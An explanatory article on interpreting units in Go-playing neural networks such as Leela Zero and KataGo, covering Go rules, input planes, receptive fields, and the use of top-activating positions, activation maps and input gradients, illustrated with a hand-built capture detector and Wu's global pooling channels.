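# Inspecting single units in Go-playing convolutional networks with top-activating positions, activation maps and input gradients

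## How a Go network represents the board

The strongest Go programs rely on a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns a board position into a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training sets the network's weights, the millions of numbers used in this calculation. The programmer decides how many intermediate values the network computes but not what any of them represents. Researchers and hobbyists have tried to find out with three fairly simple methods. They collect the positions on which one of these values is highest, draw the values over the board, or calculate how a value would change with each stone. Interpreting the resulting pictures requires some knowledge of Go and of how the network is built.

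### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A chain with one liberty is in atari. If the opponent fills that liberty, the whole chain is removed from the board. The ko rule forbids a move that restores an earlier position, which prevents players from endlessly recapturing single stones. A player who wants to recapture in this situation must first play elsewhere.

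An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that one side's stones enclose. A group with two separate eyes can't be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone placed in either has no liberties while the other is open. An eye is false if the opponent can capture some of the stones that enclose it. David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, gives a rough test in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, which counts an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of the four diagonal points around it, and real otherwise.

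Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side's score is the number of board points it occupies plus the number it surrounds, called its territory. White also receives komi, typically 7.5 points, to compensate for moving second (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*).

Expert players often count liberties differently from the rulebook. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the open-source program Leela Zero, gives the example of a group whose two liberties are an eye and a point that the opponent can't safely enter without a preparatory move. Capturing the group takes three moves, so experts would count three liberties in a fight. The commenter expects a network to track something like this looser count. If it does, a unit that matches the literal count poorly may still be related to liberties.

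### From stones to input planes

A network takes only numbers, so the program encodes the position as input planes, each a 19×19 grid of zeros and ones. One plane has a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone, another has a 1 wherever the opponent has one, and an empty point is 0 in both. Leela Zero repeats this pair for the seven previous positions and adds two planes for the colour to move, for a total of 18 planes, or 6,498 numbers. It includes the earlier positions partly because the current stones alone don't show which recapture the ko rule forbids.

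The stone planes encode whether each stone belongs to the player to move or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. If all the colours and the player to move are swapped, these planes stay the same. A unit that responds to the mover's own stones in atari will therefore respond to black stones on one turn and white stones on the next, so a picture of its activity is hard to interpret without knowing whose turn it was.

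During training these planes hold only zeros and ones, but the network also accepts values such as 0.5. According to the same comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, people used such values in Leela Zero's colour planes to imitate a smaller komi. The commenter recalls that the smaller networks tended to give reasonable in-between outputs, while some of the later, larger ones gave nonsense. Although this is only a recollection, it is a reason to be careful with any method that treats a stone as partly present.

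### Convolutions, channels and units

The first layer of the network is a convolution. A learned filter covers a 3×3 window of points, multiplies every number in the window by a weight, and adds up the results. The same filter then does this at every point of the board. Write $x_c(i,j)$ for the number in input plane $c$ at point $(i,j)$. Filter $k$, with weights $w_{k,c}$ and a constant $b_k$ called the bias, produces

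$$a_k(i,j)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1}w_{k,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. With 18 input planes a filter has 18 × 9 = 162 weights and one bias. (Leela Zero also rescales each filter's output before the ReLU, which doesn't affect what follows.)

This filter for Wu's eye test is set by hand, not taken from a trained network. On the plane of own stones, it has a weight of 1 on each of the four adjacent points and −1 on the centre. On the plane of opponent's stones, it has a weight of −½ on each of the four diagonal points. The bias is −3 and every other weight is 0. An empty point with own stones on all four sides gives 4 − 3 = 1. One opposing stone on a diagonal lowers this to ½, and two lower it to 0. With own stones on only three sides, the result is also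 0.

The 361 numbers that one filter produces form a channel, and the channel's value at one point is a unit. In this example, the channel computes whether there is an eye at each point, and a unit is the result for one point. All units in a channel share the same weights. The literature uses "neuron" for both channels and units, which can make it unclear whether a finding concerns one point or the entire board.

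The filter fails to detect eyes at the edge of the board. Its window extends past the board there, and the network fills the missing places with zeros, a practice called zero padding. These zeros have the same effect on the filter's sum as empty points. An eye on the edge has only three neighbours, so the sum is at most 3 − 3 = 0 and the unit never becomes active.

A plane full of ones fixes this, because the ones cover only the points on the board. With a weight of −1 on the four adjacent points of that plane and the bias changed to +1, the filter compares the number of own neighbours with the number of neighbours that exist. When the two are equal, the result is 1 in the middle, on the edge and in the corner (diagonals aside). AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that Leela Zero copies, had one such plane, with all ones for Black to move and all zeros for White. White's turns therefore lacked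 this marker of the edge. Leela Zero's documentation describes this slight imbalance in Black's favour, and Leela Zero uses a second colour plane to remove it.

### Residual blocks

Later layers work the same way, with the previous layer's channels in place of the input planes. Go networks usually group them into residual blocks. In the form that *Vision Transformers for Computer Go* (2023) describes, a block applies a convolution, a ReLU and another convolution, adds the block's own input to the result, and applies a final ReLU:

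$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x+C_2(\mathrm{ReLU}(C_1(x)))\big)$$

Each block adds its contribution to its input, so a channel can keep its meaning through many blocks. Channel 50 of the output, for example, starts as channel 50 of the input. Without the addition, channel 50 in one layer would have no special connection to channel 50 in the next. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports such persistent channels in Leela Zero. The largest Leela Zero network has 40 blocks of 256 channels, or 81 convolutional layers with 20,736 channels in total, too many for one person to look through by hand.

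### How far a unit reaches

A unit in the first layer depends on its own point and the points one step away, diagonals included. A second 3×3 layer on top extends this by another step. Since each residual block has two such layers, a unit after $n$ blocks can depend on points up to

$$R(n)=1+2n$$

steps away. This square, cut off at the edges of the board, is the unit's receptive field. A unit at the centre point is nine steps from every edge, so its receptive field takes in the whole board after four blocks. Opposite corners are 18 steps apart. Eight blocks reach only 17 steps, and it takes nine blocks after the first layer before a stone in one corner can affect a unit in the other.

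The formula gives an upper limit on how far away a stone can influence a unit, but a stone inside the receptive field may have no measurable effect.

The limit seems to matter in play for b6c64, a network posted in April 2025 on KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks. By the formula, its six residual blocks reach 13 steps. According to the page, the network has too few layers to take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak with very large groups and capturing races.

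KataGo networks partly get around the limit. In the Go Magic interview, Wu points out that the original design of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, passed information only between nearby points, although a local decision can depend on a ko in the opposite corner or on who is ahead. He added layers that pool values from the entire board. After such a layer, a distant stone can affect a unit immediately, but only through a board-wide summary, which presumably contains little information about the path of a single long chain.

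### Heads and search

After the last block the network splits into two heads. In Leela Zero, each head starts with a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each point separately, followed by layers that combine all points. The policy head outputs 362 numbers, one for each point and one for passing, which are then converted to probabilities. The value head outputs a single number between −1, meaning the opponent should win, and +1, meaning the player to move should win. KataGo has further outputs, including the expected owner of each point at the end of the game and the final score difference. Wu added these because a win or loss alone gives the network very little to learn from.

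A Go program normally chooses its move with a tree search instead of just playing the policy head's top move. It tries promising moves and replies to them, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, in Korea JoongAng Daily, reports that KataGo can examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. The search also supplies training material, because the program plays against itself and the policy head learns to predict the moves that come out best in the search.

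Inspecting a unit leaves out search, since an activation comes from a single pass through the network on a single position. If the network does anything like reading ahead, it must do so within its layers. The network is strong even without search. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* cites an estimate that KataGo in 2022, playing from its policy head alone, was about as good as a top-100 European player.

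### Which networks people can inspect

DeepMind never released its Go networks, so outsiders work with open-source ones. Leela Zero closely follows the AlphaGo Zero design and takes only the stones and the colour to move as input. Its developers halted the project in 2021, after KataGo had overtaken it. According to the KataGo project, the training run that ended in June 2020 produced a program significantly stronger than Leela Zero with its best 40-block networks.

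Besides the stones, KataGo's network receives features that ordinary code computes beforehand. *A very simple game*, a discussion on the Online-Go forum, quotes Wu's list of them: liberties, komi parity, regions that are safe even if their owner keeps passing, and ladders, which are chases where each attacking move puts the fleeing chain back in atari. A KataGo channel that responds to ladders may therefore just be passing on an input plane. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* uses the weaker Leela Zero for this reason, because any ladder detector in that network has to come from training.

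The newest KataGo networks have moved away from the design described above. Version 1.12.0, which KataGo's *Releases* presents as a new architecture, introduced nested blocks, so the simple formula no longer gives the receptive field from the number of blocks. The KataGo training site announced the first official release with transformer support on 29 July 2026 and began moving its main run to transformers on 25 August. A transformer's attention layers can link any two points directly, so the receptive-field argument doesn't apply to transformers. Very small networks are still appearing. Besides b6c64, there is b24c64, from September 2025, which according to KataGo's notes has a parameter count between those of the project's old 6-block and 10-block networks but may play badly when behind.

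No human can match KataGo, the program discussed here, on equal terms. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026), but he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, in each game. Shin said beforehand that humans cannot beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

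### The 2021 proposals

That gap in strength is one reason Go players became curious about the inside of the network. In *Reverse engineering neural networks*, a post on the Life in 19x19 forum, hakuseki (2021) proposed taking a Go network apart neuron by neuron, as researchers were then doing with the image classifier InceptionV1. Players were copying the AI's moves, and hakuseki hoped to state the theory behind them. The post suggested starting with a six-block network, either an older Leela Zero or a KataGo trained without the ladder inputs, and computing artificial positions that excite a neuron, with each intersection a blend of black, white and empty. The only reply recommended the more practical approach of making small changes to simple positions from just before the end of a game and seeing what happens in the network.

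Two months later, in *Challenge*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, DanielFilan (2021) set the much more ambitious goal of knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go. He was motivated by the safety of advanced AI, which on some views depends on understanding what neural networks compute, and Go offered a concrete place to practise. Someone who succeeded should be able to say, without running the program, how it would answer an opponent who copies its moves. They should also be able to write a new program that plays the same way without copying the weights. He thought Go was a good test partly because it would require understanding how a program plans as well as its visual detectors.

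Commenters doubted that the goal was well defined. Donald Hobson argued that two networks trained from different random seeds will choose different moves in many positions, and that no insight would let anyone derive choices that came from chance. DanielFilan answered that he would accept an inexact description if it captured the relevant details. Richard_Ngo objected to the word "know" and compared the task to turning an athlete's ingrained instincts into a list of propositions. DanielFilan conceded that the post probably needed rewriting and that he would be surprised if the work took less than ten person-years. Finding which stones raise a single unit's value is a much smaller job, and it can start without a definition of knowledge.

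## Three ways to inspect a unit, worked on a hand-built capture detector

The three methods are easiest to judge on a unit whose formula is in plain sight, because a reader can compare each picture with what the unit really computes. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) applies the same idea to networks that read strings of letters, with weights that the designer set by hand. The example here is a small capture detector for Go. It should become active when the player to move can capture the stone at its centre point:

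$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(z),\qquad z=3O+S_1+S_2+S_3+S_4-5$$

$O$ is 1 if the opponent has a stone on the centre point. Each of $S_1$ to $S_4$ is 1 if the player to move has a stone on the corresponding adjacent point. ("Own" below means belonging to the player to move.) As a convolution filter, the detector has a weight of 3 on the centre of the opponent's plane, a weight of 1 on each adjacent point of the own plane, and a bias of −5. It needs only two stone planes, the same number that *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) uses to encode the current position.

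An opponent's stone with $k$ own neighbours gives $z=k-2$, so the unit needs three of them to fire.

| Centre point | $z$ | $a$ | In atari? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's lone stone, three own neighbours, fourth point empty | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Opponent's stone, three own neighbours, joined to another opponent's stone | 1 | 1 | sometimes |
| Opponent's lone stone, two own neighbours, two liberties | 0 | 0 | no |
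| Opponent's lone stone on the edge, two own neighbours, one liberty | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Opponent's lone stone in the corner, one own neighbour, one liberty | −1 | 0 | yes |
| Empty point with four own neighbours | −1 | 0 | – |
| Empty point with no stones nearby | −5 | 0 | – |

The formula gives 2 when the player's own stones occupy all four sides of an opponent's stone. But that stone would have no liberties and would already have been captured, so the unit is always 0 or 1 on a legal board.

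### Collecting the top-activating positions

The first method needs a collection of positions, for example from recorded games. The researcher runs each position $x$ through the network and records the channel's 361 values $a(i,j;x)$. To rank whole positions, they condense these values into one score, usually the maximum or the mean:

$$s_{\max}(x)=\max_{i,j}a(i,j;x),\qquad s_{\mathrm{mean}}(x)=\frac{1}{361}\sum_{i,j}a(i,j;x)$$

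The top-activating positions are the $K$ positions with the highest scores. If the score is the channel's maximum activation over the board, a position with one capturable stone scores the same as a position with six. If the score is the mean, the first scores 1/361, or about 0.003, and the second about 0.017, so the list fills up with complicated fights. Someone who saw only that list might conclude that the channel responds to complicated fighting.

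A researcher can also skip the score and rank individual units. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the several meanings of one neuron in an image network, treats each location in a channel as a separate instance, so one image can supply several. A collection of 100,000 Go positions gives 36.1 million values per channel, so the top 20 represent about one value in every 1.8 million.

The raw list usually needs cleaning to remove repeats. Successive positions of a game differ by a single move, so if both players ignore a stone in atari for forty moves, that stone can fill the whole top 20, with one example for each turn of the player who could capture it. Keeping one example per game prevents this. Rotated and mirrored copies of a pattern are also repeats, since Go plays the same way in all eight orientations. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019)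 describes a Go player that runs each position through its network in all eight orientations, because the network's weights don't guarantee equivalent outputs. For the same reason, a researcher should check a unit's value in each orientation before merging rotated or mirrored examples. The capture detector gives the same value in all of them, but a trained filter might fire only when the open liberty is on the right, and rotating the examples would hide that.

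The next step is to crop each example to the unit's receptive field. For the capture detector this is a 3×3 square, and the detector uses five of its points. From the fourth residual block on, the receptive field is as large as the board, so cropping no longer helps.

In this example the cleaned list contains lone stones in atari, all with the value 1. (Because the values tie, the researcher has to draw the 20 at random. A trained channel rarely has exact ties.) It also contains stones with three neighbours of the opposite colour and a fourth of their own colour. Such a stone may be safe for the moment. If its partner has three empty points around it, the chain has three liberties, but the unit can't detect them because none of them is among the five points it uses.

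The list doesn't show the ataris that the unit misses. The unit never fires on the edge, where a lone stone in atari has only two neighbours of the other colour, so the sum is 3 + 2 − 5 = 0. It also misses a square block of four stones in atari, because each stone has two neighbours of its own colour and at most two of the other.

The examples are also misleading about the fourth neighbour. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on inspecting image networks, describes a channel whose top images all show a dog and a tennis ball, which leaves it unclear whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. The rules of Go create such coincidences. No example can show an own stone on the fourth point, because that move would have captured the centre stone. A viewer could easily think the unit needs the point to be empty, but an own stone there would raise its value. *Representation Understanding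 via Activation Maximization* (2025) raises the wider problem that real examples limit what a researcher can see, and synthesises inputs instead. For the capture detector, this would produce the impossible board with the value 2.

### Testing a label against all the stones

Suppose the viewer labels the unit "stone in atari". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that checking a label against the top examples alone is a weak test. In their terms, a label's recall is the share of highly activating inputs that fit it, and its precision is the share of fitting inputs that activate the unit. A third measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do at least one.

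The detector fires on four of eight opponent stones: two lone stones in atari, the end stone of a two-stone chain in atari, and the end stone of a two-stone chain with three liberties. It does not fire on the other four: an edge stone in atari, a stone in a square block in atari, and two lone stones with several liberties. Four possible labels score as follows.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
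|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's stone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opponent's stone in atari | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Opponent's lone stone in atari, away from the edge | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Opponent's stone with three own neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Recall is higher for the nearly useless label "opponent's stone" than for "stone in atari", and precision is highest for the label that is too narrow. Only IoU is highest for the correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks for this kind of bias on 18 measures, and only five passed both, including IoU and ordinary correlation.

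Examples from below the top would also have exposed the missing edge. *Feature Visualization*, an article on image networks, mentions that real examples have the advantage of covering the whole range of activations. The detector has no values between 0 and 1, but $z$ varies below the threshold. A sample of stones with $z=0$ would contain both ataris on the edge and stones with two liberties in the middle of the board, and a Go player would immediately notice that these don't belong together. Random points are also a useful comparison, because they show which features of the top examples are common on Go boards in general.

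In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much the top examples leave out in ResNet-50, a trained image classifier. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for each image. On average, the 15 images that activated a channel most accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, and the top 100 for 1.522%. These shares are small because the images are so few, even though each of the top 15 mattered almost nine times as much as an average image. The top tenth of all images still accounted for less than a third of the effect. A channel can also respond to something different at lower activations, as with one that responded to snow and skiing at its highest values and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

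An ordinary Go program can automatically check a label like "atari" on millions of stones, but a strong player has to judge every example for a label like "thin shape", and a random sample may contain hardly any thin shapes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) evaluated image labels with about 30 times fewer judgments than uniform sampling needs. They mostly showed people images on which the unit was active and a second model predicted that the label applied, then corrected the estimate for the uneven sampling. They found that choosing images in rough proportion to the squared activation also worked well without a second model, so a Go player with one evening to judge positions could choose them this way.

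### Drawing the activation map

In the second method, the researcher runs a single position through the network once and draws the channel's 361 values over the board, one coloured square per point. For the capture detector, most of the board is blank, with a bright square on each opponent's stone that has the player's own stones on three neighbouring points.

A fixed colour scale, for example one that ends at the channel's 99.9th percentile over the whole collection, makes a channel's activation maps comparable across positions. If each map instead uses full brightness for its own maximum, a channel that peaks at 0.05 in one position looks as active as it does when it peaks at 1 in another. In that case, the researcher should at least print the maximum next to each map.

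The researcher must also decide whether to show negative values. The ReLU removes them, but the researcher may prefer to draw $z$, which shows how close the unit came to firing at points where its output is zero. For the capture detector, the map of $z$ is rather confusing, because an opponent's stone with no own neighbours has $z=-2$, while an empty point inside an own eye has $z=-1$ and so looks more like a capture. In a residual block, the researcher must also choose between drawing the block's output, which has passed through a ReLU, and the contribution that the block adds to its input, which can be negative. If the caption is only "channel 50", the reader can't tell which of these the map shows.

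In maps with both positive and negative values, red usually marks inputs that raise an output and blue marks inputs that lower it (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). Ancona and colleagues describe this convention for maps of the input, but it also suits activation maps if white is exactly zero. Smilkov and colleagues, in a passage reproduced in Fleuret's lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, found that the choice of colours can strongly affect the impression a map makes. Their maps of photographs were clearer when they ignored the sign, because an object can be lighter or darker than its background. A Go player would rarely want to ignore it, since the sign distinguishes stones that raise the output from those that lower it.

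A bright point shows where a unit fires but not why. The lone stone in atari and the end stone of the chain with three liberties are equally bright, so the map doesn't distinguish them. The location may also be misleading. Shifting all the detector's weights by one point would put the bright point next to the capturable stone instead of on it, and later layers could use the channel just as well. Deep in the network, a unit's receptive field covers the whole board, so the stones that make it fire may be far from the bright point.

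Drawing the map twice, once with each player to move, also helps. The capture detector marks different stones each time. If a channel marks the same points both times, it probably responds to something that doesn't depend on whose turn it is.

### Calculating the input gradient

The third method asks how the unit's value would change with each number in the encoded board. The input gradient of a unit is the set of all these rates,

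$$G_c(p)=\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_c(p)}$$

where $x_c(p)$ is the number in input plane $c$ at point $p$. In the first layer there is only one ReLU to consider. It passes changes on if its input is positive and blocks them otherwise, so the chain rule gives

$$G_c(p)=\mathbf{1}[z>0]\;w_c(p)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z>0]$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if not, and $w_c(p)$ is the filter's weight on that input. For a deeper unit, Ancona and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over all the paths that lead from the input number to the unit. Each path contributes the product of its weights, unless it runs through a ReLU that is off, in which case it contributes nothing. The addition in a residual block provides an extra path with a weight of 1.

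One backward pass, a calculation that starts at the unit and works back to the board, produces all these numbers, 6,498 of them for Leela Zero. Fleuret shows how to compute the gradient of an image classifier's output in PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks. To inspect a unit, the researcher computes the gradient of that unit's value instead.

For the lone stone in atari, $O=S_1=S_2=S_3=1$ and $S_4=0$, which gives $z=1$, so the ReLU is on. The gradient is 3 for the opponent's stone at the centre and 1 for the player's own stone on each of the four adjacent points, including the empty one. It is 0 for an opponent's stone on the empty point. The unit evidently doesn't need the fourth point to be empty, contrary to what the top-activating positions suggested.

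The gradient also makes a prediction. If the position changes from $x$ to $x'$, the unit should change by about

$$\widehat{\Delta a}=\sum_{c,p}G_c(p)\,\big(x'_c(p)-x_c(p)\big)$$

An own stone on the empty point should therefore raise $a$ from 1 to 2, and it would if only $S_4$ changed. But this move captures the centre stone, so $O$ falls to 0, $z$ becomes 0 + 4 − 5 = −1, and $a$ drops to 0.

The gradient correctly describes how the unit responds when one input number changes and all the others stay the same. A legal move, however, can change many numbers at once. It also passes the turn, which swaps the own and opponent's planes. After the capture, the surrounding stones belong to the opponent of the player to move, and $z$ is −5. Even a quiet move on the other side of the board would turn the unit off, because the stone in atari would then be in the own plane. To study the effect of a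 stone, it is therefore better to edit the board and keep the same player to move. Applying the capture rule to the edited board and running the network again gives the exact value.

Another mismatch is the size of the change. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) describes the gradient as the best linear estimate of the effect of a small step, but a stone is either there or not, so the step is always a full 1. Going by the gradient, removing the centre stone from the atari should lower $a$ by 3, to −2, but the ReLU stops it at 0. Removing any one of the three own neighbours also gives 0. All four stones therefore matter equally under removal, a simple form of occlusion, although the gradient is three times as large at the centre as at each neighbour.

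### When the unit is silent

If the opponent's stone has only one own neighbour, $z=3+1-5=-1$, so the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero at every point of the board. The map is blank, as it would be for a unit that ignored the position, even though two more own neighbours would switch this unit on. With two own neighbours, $z=0$ and the gradient is still zero, although one more would switch the unit on. The gradient is also zero for the missed atari on the edge, so it doesn't show why the unit missed it.

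*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a basic weakness of gradient methods. It also affects other functions that flatten out. As the designer of one hand-built network in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* made its internal switches more abrupt, its accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100%. The share of blank maps also rose, from 0.2% to 99.8%, so a blank map can come from a network that does its task perfectly.

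For the capture detector, this is easily fixed by taking the gradient of $z$ instead of $a$. In every board position, that gradient is 3 at the centre and 1 on each adjacent point. In a deep network, this change bypasses only the last ReLU, and inactive units in earlier layers still pass no gradient.

Another remedy is SmoothGrad, which Fleuret describes. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 on every input number, $z$ for the stone with one own neighbour varies around −1 with a standard deviation of about 0.9. $z$ is positive in roughly 13% of the noisy copies, so the averaged gradient is about 0.4 at the centre and 0.13 on each adjacent point. This pattern is right, and the small size of the gradient shows that the unit is some way from firing. The drawback is that the network has to process boards with fractional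 or negative stones, which it never saw in training.

Gradient maps need a separate check because they can look convincing without depending much on what the network has learned. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the top-layer weights of image classifiers. The classifiers stopped working, but several kinds of gradient map hardly changed. To test a unit in a late block of a Go network the same way, one can scramble the unit's weights and redraw the map. If the map still highlights the same stones, it probably reflects the board more than the unit.

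### Gradient times input

The gradient includes points where nothing stands. To see what the stones on the board contribute, a common method multiplies each gradient by the input number itself:

$$R_c(p)=x_c(p)\,G_c(p)$$

For the lone stone in atari, this gives 3 at the centre, 1 for each of the three own stones and 0 for the empty point. The total is 6, and subtracting the bias of 5 leaves 1, the unit's value. Ancona and colleagues call the plain gradient a local method because it describes how the unit responds to small changes around the position. They contrast it with global methods, which measure what an input contributes compared with a baseline. Here the baseline is zero, which in the stone planes means an empty board.

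Gradient times input is always zero at empty points in the stone planes, because the input there is zero. The eye filter from the previous section needs an empty centre point, so it has a weight of −1 for an own stone there. This −1 appears in the plain gradient but not in gradient times input. Liberties are empty points, so a researcher looking for units that track them should keep both maps.

The contributions are also hard to read as shares of the activation, since they add up to 6 for a unit whose value is 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with a single ReLU that has a bias of −10. The input's contribution is 0 when the input is just below 10, but jumps to 10 when it is just above, although the output is still almost zero. The capture detector has a similar jump. With two own neighbours,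 every contribution is 0, and a third neighbour raises the activation by 1 and the total contribution by 6.

The DeepLIFT method compares the position with a reference that the researcher chooses. With the empty board as the reference, $z$ rises from −5 to 1 and $a$ rises from 0 to 1. Each unit of change in $z$ therefore contributes 1/6 to $a$, so the centre stone gets ½ and each own stone 1/6, which add up to 1. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient as all the stones are scaled up together from 0 to 1. It gives the same shares here because the ReLU is active only over the last sixth of that path. These shares are easier to explain to a Go player than 3, 1, 1, 1 and −5, but they depend on the choice of reference.

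Moving part of the capture detector's constant from the bias to a plane of ones lets the detector handle the edge, as the same plane did for the eye filter. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) lists such a plane among AlphaGo's inputs. The detector gets a weight of −1 on the four adjacent points of that plane, and its bias changes from −5 to −1. A lone stone in atari now gives 1 in the middle (3 + 3 − 4 − 1), on the edge (3 + 2 − 3 − 1) and in the corner (3 + 1 − 2 − 1).

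In the middle of the board this is the same function as before, but summing gradient times input over the planes gives a different map. The centre still gets 3, the three own stones get 1 − 1 = 0, and the empty point gets −1. The surrounding stones now seem unimportant only because part of the bias has moved into a plane. It is safer to draw the stone planes separately and leave the constant planes out of the map.

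### From input planes to stones

A gradient has a value for every plane, which has to be converted into a value for stones to be useful to a player. This is simple if each colour has one plane and the changes to the board don't affect any other planes.

| Change at point $p$ | Predicted change in $a$ |
|---|---|
| Empty to own stone | $G_{\text{own}}(p)$ |
| Empty to opponent's stone | $G_{\text{opp}}(p)$ |
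| Own stone to empty | $-G_{\text{own}}(p)$ |
| Opponent's stone to own stone | $G_{\text{own}}(p)-G_{\text{opp}}(p)$ |

Averaging the gradient over input planes, however, can cancel values of opposite sign. *Visualise Heatmaps*, a chess tutorial from lczerolens, first plots the gradient for a single piece plane and then the mean over the first 12 of 112 planes. In Go, if a unit's gradient at a point were +1 for an own stone and −1 for an opponent's stone, the mean would be zero, although changing the colour of a stone there would have the largest predicted effect.

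Some networks, including the one in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, have a third plane for empty points. Exactly one of the three planes then has a 1 at each point, which makes the individual gradients ambiguous. Suppose the detector's weights for one adjacent point are 1 for own, 0 for opponent and 0 for empty. Changing them to 2, 1 and 1 and lowering the bias by 1 leaves the unit's value the same everywhere in the middle of the board. But the gradients change, and the new ones seem to show that an opponent's stone on that point raises the unit's value. The difference between two states of the point is the same in both versions. For example, going from empty to own adds 1 − 0 in the first and 2 − 1 in the second.

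Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, found this problem in networks that read DNA, where each place holds exactly one of four letters. They subtract the mean of the gradients at each place, which turns both versions above into ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓. On artificial sequences with known patterns, this correction consistently improved the maps. Using it on Leela Zero's stone planes would be a mistake, because an empty point is 0 in both. The detector's gradients of 1 for own and 0 for opponent would become ½ and −½, and the map would wrongly show that an opponent's stone on the empty point lowers the unit's value.

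The correction doesn't help with combinations that never occur. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) gives the example of a place in an RNA sequence that is always G. The data can't determine how a model would respond to an A there, but the corrected gradient still includes a value for it. The fourth neighbour of a stone in atari is a similar case. No legal position has an own stone there while the other four stones remain, so training never directly tests the network's response to this arrangement. The hand-built unit has a definite weight for this case, but in a deep trained network the gradient at such a point may be little more than a guess.

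KataGo's input needs more care, because one new stone changes several planes. Besides the planes for the two colours, Wu lists planes for stones with one, two and three liberties, for the last five moves and for ladders. The prediction formula still works if $x'$ is the complete encoding of the new position, with all these planes recalculated. The gradient for the stone planes alone can be misleading. If $L$ is the plane of stones with one liberty, $\mathrm{ReLU}(L+O-1)$ detects every opponent's stone in atari, including those on the edge and in large chains. Its gradient is 1 at the centre in both $L$ and $O$, and zero for all the surrounding stones. Those stones cause the atari, but the code that counts liberties runs before the network, so the gradient, which stops at the network's input, doesn't include their effect.

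Leela Zero's history planes require a sum. A stone that has been on the board for at least eight positions appears as a 1 in eight planes, so the prediction for adding or removing it, along with its past, is

$$\widehat{\Delta a}=\pm\sum_{t=0}^{7}G_{\text{own},t}(p)$$

where $t=0$ is the current position and larger values of $t$ are further back. For a stone that the last move placed, only the term for $t=0$ counts. The sum can also conceal a simple pattern. A unit with a gradient of +2 for a stone in the current position and −2 for the same stone one position earlier has a sum of zero for every old stone. For a stone that has just arrived it is 2, so this unit responds to the latest move, and the researcher can only see this by drawing the planes for $t=0$ and $t=1$ separately.

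## Sixteen pooled channels in a network trained on human games

In December 2017, before he wrote KataGo, David Wu added a small side calculation to a Go network and drew activation maps to see what it had learned. The network had about 250,000 weights and was trained only to predict the next move in human games. Wu had no formula to check the maps against, as there was for the capture detector, so he had to use his own knowledge of Go to recognise the patterns.

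The side calculation was meant to let the network use facts about the whole board, such as the presence of a ko. Before recapturing in a ko, a player usually makes a ko threat, a move elsewhere that would do serious damage if the opponent ignored it. An otherwise pointless move can therefore become the best one because of a ko on the far side of the board, and a small network may have too few layers to connect the two.

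### How the pooling works

Next to the ordinary convolution in the policy head, a second 3×3 convolution computes 16 extra channels. Write $g_k(i,j)$ for the value of extra channel $k$ at point $(i,j)$. The network condenses each of these channels into its mean, maximum and standard deviation over the board, a step called global pooling:

$$\mu_k=\frac{1}{361}\sum_{i,j}g_k(i,j),\qquad m_k=\max_{i,j}g_k(i,j),\qquad \sigma_k=\sqrt{\frac{1}{361}\sum_{i,j}\big(g_k(i,j)-\mu_k\big)^2}$$

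This leaves 48 numbers for the entire board. A matrix of learned weights converts them into one number $\beta_n$ for each ordinary channel $p_n$ of the policy head, and the network adds this number at every point:

$$h_n(i,j)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(p_n(i,j)+\beta_n\big),\qquad \beta_n=\sum_{k=1}^{16}\big(A_{nk}\,\mu_k+B_{nk}\,m_k+D_{nk}\,\sigma_k\big)$$

A last convolution turns the channels $h_n$ into a score for each move. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

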